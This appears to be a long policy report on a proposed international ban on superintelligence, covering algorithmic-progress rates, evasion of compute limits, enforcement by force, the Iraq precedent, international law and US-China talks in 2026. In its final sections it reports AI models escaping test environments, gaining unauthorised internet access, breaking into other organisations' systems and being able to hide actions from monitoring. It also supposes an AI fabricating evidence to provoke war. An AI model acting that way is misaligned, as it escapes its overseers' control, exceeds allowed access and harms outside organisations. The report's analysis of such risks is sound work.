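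Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure using price data. The price of a given level of performance on several tests had been falling five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate of several times a year, possibly ten or more.

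MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figures. It measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell, using only models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the results was a sixtyfold reduction per year, and the median was sixteenfold. For the following year, the essay predicted a reduction of about twentyfold, but this forecast was very uncertain, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and two hundredfold.

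Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's essay measures how fast followers catch up with a level someone has already reached, and followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its outputs. Nobody has built a superintelligence to copy, so progress towards one may be slower. The data are also thin. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, the yearly improvement ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

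The rate of algorithmic progress may depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. If that is typical, some of the progress credited to better methods comes from the growth in computing power, and a treaty that froze the size of training runs would slow that progress too. Small hidden clusters would also gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

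All these rates come from a world in which AI research is legal and extremely well paid. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. The last column below assumes progress slows to a tenth of its earlier speed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 | Years at a tenth of the speed |
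|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 42 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 26 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 17 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 11 |

Without a research ban, the limits would last a few years at best, which is far too short if the safety problem takes decades. A ban might make them last long enough, but progress could slow much less than research effort, because the first researchers to quit may be the least productive and AI systems may replace them. A single discovery could also shorten that time by several years. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

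### Scattered chips and ordinary computers

A cheater could also spread a training run over many small clusters. At the speed assumed above, ten clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, using chips that cost about $5 million. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have trouble finding ten rooms with 16 chips each.

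The cheat would gain little from that run, since dozens of existing models took more compute to train. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 H100s, or 500 such rooms, and more in practice because slow connections leave chips idle. That many purchases, electricity bills and technicians would be hard to hide, though perhaps not for a government. Scher and Thiergart consider scattered training a serious problem and conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. The draft's other defence is a ban on research into better methods of scattered training.

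The draft counts any hardware that can be adapted for AI and measures its total computing power. It would therefore cover the tens of thousands of ordinary servers that some critics think a determined state would use instead of AI chips. Ordinary processors are also much slower at this work, so a frontier run would need so many of them that its electricity use might reveal it. But ordinary servers have many legitimate uses, and inspectors could not visit every office that has some.

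Methods that need little compute are the hardest for the treaty to stop. Today's AI learns from far more data than a person does, so there are probably much more efficient ways to learn. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would fail if a completely different approach to AI succeeded with few chips, and that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue one. Their only answer is the research ban, which would be weakest against such a small group. They reasonably hope that most scientists would rather have a legal career, but the ban has to hold for decades, and a few scientists who chose otherwise could be enough to defeat it.

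### How much warning there would be

The draft lets the world keep its AI chips, so a country that openly abandoned the treaty could start training at once. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the banned level in about three hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in twelve days. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and a country that had obeyed the research ban would also have to catch up on years of missed research, but a lack of chips would not delay it for long.

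Governments could lengthen this breakout time by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave other countries plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because destroying the chips would also end the use of today's AI, and they think strong inspections and a firm will to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning. Their plan therefore depends heavily on governments having that will, and they showed little of it when North Korea cheated.

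They mention some intermediate options. The Council could cap the number of new chips each year. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew a licence. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Any of these would make a quick breakout harder, but each would also give rivals power over computers that banks and hospitals use. The two countries might find that harder to accept than the ban itself.

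### Whether a ban needs tyranny

A treaty that requires registering computers, inspecting private code and tracking where scientists work could help an oppressive government. The draft proposes embedding Chinese auditors in some American organisations, and its notes suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers of the methods he lists.

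Scher and colleagues reply that the race is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might gain more power than any government has ever had, and no one else could take it back. They add that states already restrict the publication of nuclear research, control exports and carry out extensive surveillance. They propose to limit the new powers through narrow mandates, openness and joint control.

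The reply about concentrated power persuades only people who think someone could control a superintelligence. But MIRI expects the first one to obey nobody, which would leave a choice between some extra surveillance and extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be neither controllable by a few people nor deadly has no reason to accept either comparison.

How much surveillance the treaty needs depends mostly on how well the research ban works. At first, inspectors would concentrate on data centres and on thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, without intruding on anyone else. If training kept needing less computing power, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one, and eventually to the level of a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say that it would be wrong to try. They argue that restricting the freedom of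 a small profession would protect everyone else's privacy.

### What the world would give up

The world would also lose the possible benefits of more advanced AI under the treaty. Scher and colleagues list this among the plan's disadvantages, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of America's lead. They would keep today's models in use and encourage medical and scientific AI built for one purpose. That would preserve many benefits, but a general system that could have cured a disease would arrive decades late or never, and people would die of the disease in the meantime.

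They answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than society accepts from nuclear power stations or anything else. This argument is strong for somebody who believes that number, but somebody who puts the risk at one in a million would be right to find the sacrifices absurd. The treaty's design can't settle which estimate is better.

### Whether a flawed treaty is worse than none

Some critics accept the danger and still oppose a treaty. They expect honest countries and cautious companies to obey it while dictatorships cheat, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. The first superintelligence would then come from a secret military programme instead of a company that at least worries about safety. Some of these critics fear a superintelligence that serves a dictator more than one that kills everybody.

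Anyone breaking the treaty would work under worse conditions than developers do now, with fewer chips, no open recruitment and no new foreign models to copy. Every country except the United States and China would also start from behind. The two leaders' head start might last only a couple of years if nobody else obeyed the treaty, but export controls and inspections should extend it.

The disagreement is about how much it matters who builds superintelligence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a secret project has a 30% chance of building superintelligence during the ban, and that the result would be catastrophic 90% of the time. The treaty then carries a 27% risk of catastrophe. That is much safer than an open race that is certain to produce superintelligence and has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, but worse than a race in which careful companies could bring the risk down to 20%.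 MIRI puts the risk of the race far above 50%, so it would prefer a treaty even with a lot of cheating.

Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the treaty's checks would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A leader in that position would have a strong incentive to believe faulty intelligence about a rival.

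### Starting small, and starting soon

Scher and colleagues say that governments are not about to sign, so their draft includes a hypothetical path of six stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then give each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections, and the treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problem and then building superintelligence carefully.

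The treaty would last indefinitely, but its rules could be relaxed once safety researchers had spent several years successfully solving such problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a single, internationally supervised project existed to use them. The draft doesn't set a numerical threshold or test for any of these conditions, so a government that wanted to resume development early could argue that they had been met, although the other member of the Council would have to agree.

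The slow path conflicts with Scher and colleagues' claim that the treaty gets harder to enforce every year. They thought it would probably work if governments adopted it soon. Since then, more chips have spread around the world, and newer models get some of their ability from extra computation when they answer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what every copy is doing, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and might be impossible.

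*The Closing Window* (2026) says that if nothing interrupted progress, the compute needed for a catastrophically dangerous model would fall between threefold and sixtyfold a year, eventually reaching what a single consumer graphics card can supply. A ban that relies on counting chips would probably stop working well before then.

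## Using force against a state that defies a ban

MIRI's draft treaty would let member states attack a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, once diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already proposed such attacks in a March 2023 article for TIME, where he also called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He had refused to sign a recent open letter that called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, because he thought it asked for too little.

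Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted states to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the limit on training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a war less than the collapse of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

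### How people misquoted the proposal

Many people remember the article as a call to bomb data centres, and some claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons on them. Vice wrote in its headline that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately but shortened it to "bomb datacenters" in the page's web address.

Yudkowsky replied within two days that he meant conventional weapons, and that any nuclear attack would be the other side's retaliation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he calls the phrases people attributed to him fabrications. He had described states protecting a ban that was otherwise working, which is very different from one man attacking one data centre with a truck bomb while the others keep running.

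Yudkowsky is right about the quotations, but his alarmed critics understood some of the article correctly. It ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and it proposed attacking a country that might never have agreed to the ban. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is far lower than he does could understand the article correctly and still be horrified.

### Why he wants the threat announced

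Yudkowsky compares enforcement of a ban with taxation. Governments back tax collection with force, but people who pay their taxes don't get shot. He wants countries to know just as clearly what would provoke an attack, so that they don't do it and nobody has to attack.

This is why he insists on blunt language. In his 2026 essay, he cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness. He adds that Saddam Hussein may have misread American diplomats before invading Kuwait in 1990.

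The Polish example also shows that a clear warning can fail if the state being warned doesn't believe it. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and signed a formal alliance with it in August. But Hitler had watched Britain give way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and he doubted that it would fight.

Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole AI chips and built a data centre that nobody could monitor, he would have diplomats explain that the project terrified the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its rulers, but he would not let the fear of retaliation stop the attack.

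In a note on the TIME article, he applied the same reasoning to Russia. If the allies sincerely believed that a Russian data centre might kill everyone, they should say so and say what they would do. Even if the allies were wrong about AI, Russia would need to know how they were going to act.

Yudkowsky also admits that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

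### The draft treaty's rules for an attack

Scher and colleagues turned the idea into rules. A member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

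The attacker would judge the evidence on its own. The treaty's Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Requiring the Council's approval beforehand would prevent some mistakes, but it would also let either country protect a violator.

Scher and colleagues cite the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s as a precedent. Their account ends with the American and British bombing of 1998, but the war that began in 2003 is just as relevant.

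### How inspectors disarmed Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive it out, and an American-led coalition did so in early 1991. The ceasefire terms ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres and all work on a nuclear bomb. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would find and destroy the weapons, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. Sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

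Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. That September inspectors found documents about the bomb programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

The inspections still achieved a great deal. UNSCOM destroyed or supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material. In 1996 inspectors demolished al-Hakam, a factory that Iraq had used to make anthrax but had described as an animal-feed plant.

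Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, but they also caused severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Incomes collapsed, and many families depended on government rations. The most widely quoted figures for child deaths relied on data gathered with the Iraqi government's help, and later surveys did not support them.

The pressure gradually stopped working. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Saddam's security services, which gave Iraq a genuine grievance. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating and the inspectors withdrew. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox to punish it for obstructing inspections. Iraq responded by keeping inspectors out for almost four years.

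### The war over weapons Iraq no longer had

By late 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of their evidence was ambiguous, and some was false. Most agencies thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball had invented his story about mobile germ laboratories.

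In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, and inspectors returned. In less than four months, the UN's new inspection body carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had about 70 destroyed, but found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme either. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

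After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Soldiers found old chemical shells from before 1991, but no active arsenal. Saddam had hoped to restart some of the work once sanctions ended. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

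Inspections and sanctions had therefore worked, but Iraq could not prove it. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records, so nobody could account for everything it had once owned. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had expected a few days of bombing, as in 1998, not an invasion.

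Iraq fits poorly with Yudkowsky's idea of avoidable force. It could have opened its sites and records much sooner, but in 2003 it could not avoid an attack by giving up weapons it did not have. American officials had also weakened its incentive to comply. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 removing Saddam became official American policy. The draft treaty bans using force to change a regime and requires the attacker to say what would end an attack. These rules would help with this problem if the attacker obeyed them.

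A similar mistake could happen with AI chips. Before the ban began, a country might have scrapped some of its chips, resold some or lost some to smugglers. If its records were poor, inspectors would be looking for chips it no longer had, and its rivals might assume it was hiding them.

More inspections would help, because the inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies. But the draft treaty would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council raised the limit. Inspectors would be at the declared data centres all the time, but the cap would apply to suspicious sites elsewhere, where a hidden project would be.

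A mistaken airstrike on one warehouse would do far less damage than the invasion of Iraq did. But if the warehouse belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, the strike could quickly escalate into a conflict that did as much damage.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The threat Yudkowsky proposes would therefore need a legal basis even if nobody carried it out. Sanctions are generally lawful, but a cyberattack can count as force if it causes enough physical damage.

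The Charter has two main exceptions to this rule. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack begins, when it has no time to respond in any other way. Scher and colleagues rely on this right and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting early.

That stretches self-defence a long way. A company training an AI may intend no harm, and the danger might be months away or never materialise. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

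A state can sometimes excuse an otherwise illegal act by pleading necessity, meaning that the act was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that had run aground in international waters off Cornwall, to limit the pollution. No government protested. But the crew had abandoned the ship, and Britain did not attack another country's territory. International law does not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression.

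The other exception, authorisation by the Security Council, is much stronger. The Council can declare a threat to international peace, impose sanctions and authorise force even when no armed attack has occurred. In 2014 it described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat to peace. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it.

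States sometimes attack without the Council's permission. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over the killing and expulsion of Albanians in Kosovo, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". In 2003 the United States and Britain failed to win support for a second resolution on Iraq, so they argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the authority to use force that the Council had granted in 1990. Most international lawyers rejected that argument.

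### Why a state that never signed is a harder case

A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. A member that secretly trained a forbidden model would have accepted both the ban and its enforcement clause. Its consent would strengthen the political case for force, but the UN Charter overrides other treaties, so the members of an AI treaty could not authorize an attack through that treaty alone.

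A non-member has not agreed to the rules and would have had no vote on them. If it obtained AI chips despite the members' export controls and trained a large model to study a disease that rich countries neglected, it could reasonably question their right to bomb it. The draft reserves force for projects aimed at superintelligence, but the attacker would decide whether a project had that aim.

Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would kill people in countries that never consented to the danger. In his notes on the TIME article, he concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. But he thinks no plan could work if every country had to agree voluntarily.

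The Security Council could partly solve this problem, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test, even though North Korea had already left the NPT. A similar resolution could make a ban on superintelligence binding on all members. The Council would still have to authorise any military attack separately.

| The violator | What it has accepted | Strongest legal basis for attacking it |
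|---|---|---|
| A member that cheats | The ban and its enforcement clause | Security Council authorisation, with its earlier consent as political support |
| A member that leaves | The ban, until its withdrawal takes effect | Security Council authorisation |
| A country that never joined | Nothing beyond the UN Charter | Security Council authorisation |
| A country with a veto | Whatever it has signed | A contested claim of self-defence, since it can block authorisation |

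### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Critics doubt that great powers would fight to uphold an agreement. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight.

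The Ukrainian case is a warning, but the 1994 agreement never promised military intervention, and Western leaders did not think Russia's invasion would kill everyone in their countries. They might take bigger risks to stop superintelligence if they believed it would kill everyone there.

Whether a strike looks justified depends heavily on that belief. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that leaders think an illegal project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that an airstrike would have a 50% chance of stopping it for good. The strike would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If it carried a 2% risk of nuclear war, it would look justified even to someone who considered nuclear war as bad as extinction. But if leaders thought the project had only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the strike would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and few would accept a 2%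 chance of nuclear war for that.

A government considering whether to defy the ban would have to guess which of these estimates its enemies believed. It would learn little from speeches and more from seeing the United States and China shut down their own most advanced projects, because governments would be unlikely to give up so much over a danger they thought was imaginary. A country that kept racing while threatening others would seem to want only to stay ahead.

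Giving in to a threat can also invite more threats. If China ordered the United States to close OpenAI or face airstrikes, an American president would almost certainly refuse, partly to discourage further demands. A general rule that also bound China would be easier to accept. But a country that had no part in making the rule might see its enforcement as little different from blackmail.

### Whether enforcement could cause the disaster

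The worst outcome would be a nuclear war over a data centre that was never going to produce superintelligence. Even a limited nuclear war could kill millions of people, and it would probably destroy the cooperation that the ban depended on. Survivors who blamed the war on fear of AI might also be much less willing to listen to warnings about it. An advanced AI trying to escape human control might fabricate evidence of a hidden data centre to provoke such a war.

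Another objection is that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. It could spend far more on safety research, cut off a violator's chip supply and disconnect the violator from the internet. Yudkowsky, like Scher and colleagues, also wants diplomacy to come before force, so the disagreement is about what to do if these measures fail. Sanctions, for example, might work too slowly against a project that needed only months to finish.

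The supply of chips makes military force less necessary against most countries. A small country outside the treaty would have to smuggle or steal its chips, so it would have trouble assembling enough and even more trouble replacing any that were destroyed. One strike could therefore set it back for years, although it might hide its next project better.

### If the United States and China both want the ban

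If China feared the data centre in Yudkowsky's North Korean example as much as the United States did, it could put enormous pressure on North Korea before anyone launched a missile. China accounts for more than nine tenths of North Korea's trade and supplies most of its oil. China might still fear a North Korean collapse, as it did in 1993, but probably less than a data centre that might kill everyone in China.

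Joint enforcement would also protect against false alarms. American and Chinese intelligence agencies have different sources and seldom share political motives, so a claim that convinced both would deserve more trust than one made by the United States alone. In 2003 China, France and Russia wanted the inspections in Iraq to continue. If the United States had needed China's agreement, the invasion might not have happened.

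Russia would remain a serious problem. It has thousands of nuclear warheads and plenty of energy, and it could veto any Security Council resolution authorising an attack on it. But it cannot make advanced AI chips in large numbers, and it has relied heavily on Chinese electronics since its invasion of Ukraine. Together, the United States and China could do much more to keep chips out of Russia than either could alone.

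### If one of them breaks it

If the United States or China broke the ban, the formal means of enforcement would mostly fail. The violator could veto any Security Council resolution. It could also use its seat on the draft treaty's Executive Council to block inspections and calls for sanctions. The draft would still let the other country attack, but that country would have to rely on its own intelligence and bomb a nuclear power, and the standoff would look much like MAIM.

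The other country would still have some peaceful options. It could publish its evidence, cut off trade in chips and the materials for making them, and encourage the violator's scientists to speak out. It could also threaten to restart its own AI projects. That might deter a government that was cheating to get ahead, because its lead would shrink as soon as its rival resumed work. But carrying out the threat would restart the race, so anyone who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be reluctant to do it.

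The other country might also have very little time to respond, because the violator would still have its chips. Both governments would know from inspections where the large data centres were. This would help the other country plan an attack, but it would also give the violator a reason to fear one and perhaps to strike first.

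## What governments and companies did in 2026

Any plan to enforce a ban on superintelligence assumes that the United States and China have agreed to one. In 2026 the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times by the end of November. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither government committed to slowing AI development.

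### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At their first summit of the year, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials saw a selfish reason to take part, since the talks could show Washington how far China had got with AI and where it was vulnerable.

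Xi visited Washington in September. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's name is misleading, because Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". He thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The talks may well cover machines that surpass people at everything, but the announcement doesn't require it.

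Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would presumably include an AI agent escaping from a company's systems and breaking into somebody else's. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it won't expose a secret training run, because a government that wanted to hide one would not report it.

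Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries would keep competing.

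The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff (2026) reported. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they have yet to decide which military actions count as major. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises restrict what armed forces may let an AI do, but not how capable the AI may become.

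BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails". VOA and Rediff do not mention it, so the claim deserves little weight until another source confirms it.

Military contacts also grew in November, when American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A treaty that put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres would be much harder to agree. In early December Trump and Xi were days away from a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Florida.

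### What each government says it wants

Trump has publicly explained why he won't slow AI development. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", conceded it had "some bad elements", and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. He had said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks with China must not "drift toward global governance".

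Bessent gives a more specific reason. He argues that American laboratories must stay ahead so that they can counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

Beijing talks more about controlling AI. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged Trump to work with him to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the reports of the meeting mention no Chinese offer to slow down, and Xi has other reasons to want calm relations with the US. One, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, is a leadership congress in 2027, where he is likely to seek a fourth term.

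Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two countries' leaders. It held off retaliating, and a few days later extended its pause on export curbs for several minerals that American industry needs.

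The US government was trying to slow China's AI industry while refusing to slow its own. US control over chips would help enforce a ban on building superintelligence if the two countries ever agreed to one. Without a ban, that control gives the Chinese government reason to suspect that the United States talks about safety to keep China behind.

### The case for winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument for racing before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The argument starts from four assumptions:

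1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it could dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. Another country is racing already, or will.

Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so it is better to have it early. They also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too.

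The events of 2026 give that last claim only limited support. OpenAI used its own AI agents to search for flaws in the systems meant to contain its models, and the agents found some that were previously unknown. However, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models at the time, so the work needed good models but did not require training better ones.

The case for racing depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If China is certain to race, an American pause may only change who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified in that case, but they think China's course is uncertain and depends partly on what the United States does. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, and argue that racing endangers even the likely winner, partly because it gives rivals a reason for preventive war.

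Their answer is persuasive about undecided governments. It is harder to apply to November 2026, when the US government had ruled out slowing AI development and the Chinese government was looking for ways around American chip controls. Each could reasonably take the other's behaviour as proof of the fourth assumption.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says one kind of training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

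The second pause began in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI tightened its defences, tested them with teams of AI agents and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But the company did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For those three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements, including a rival deciding whether to pause as well, could have believed that training was still paused.

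Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI, the closest thing to the independent oversight that House Democrats had asked for. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

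Anthropic also stopped some work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No company is publicly known to have slowed down because a competitor had. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together, but each company was dealing with its own security failures. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. The launches are weak evidence about whether either company slowed its training, since both must have finished most of the work on those models earlier. Either could have slowed its training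 during the pause without outsiders noticing.

The pauses were also too short to do anyone much harm. A company that paused for eleven days might lose its place at the top of a ranking for a while, but Chinese developers were months behind. OpenAI also had a direct interest in containing its own agents, which had already attacked other organisations. A halt would mean stopping for years because of a danger that the company's competitors might not believe in.

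### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

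The companies first took up the easiest proposal, admitting evaluators. Doing so doesn't put a company behind its competitors, whereas slowing down alone probably would. Companies might avoid this by slowing down together, but an agreement to delay their products could break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its reported terms put no limit on training, and no Chinese company signed it. The auditors could be useful later, since a treaty's inspectors would need similar access to the companies.

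### How fast Washington acted in June

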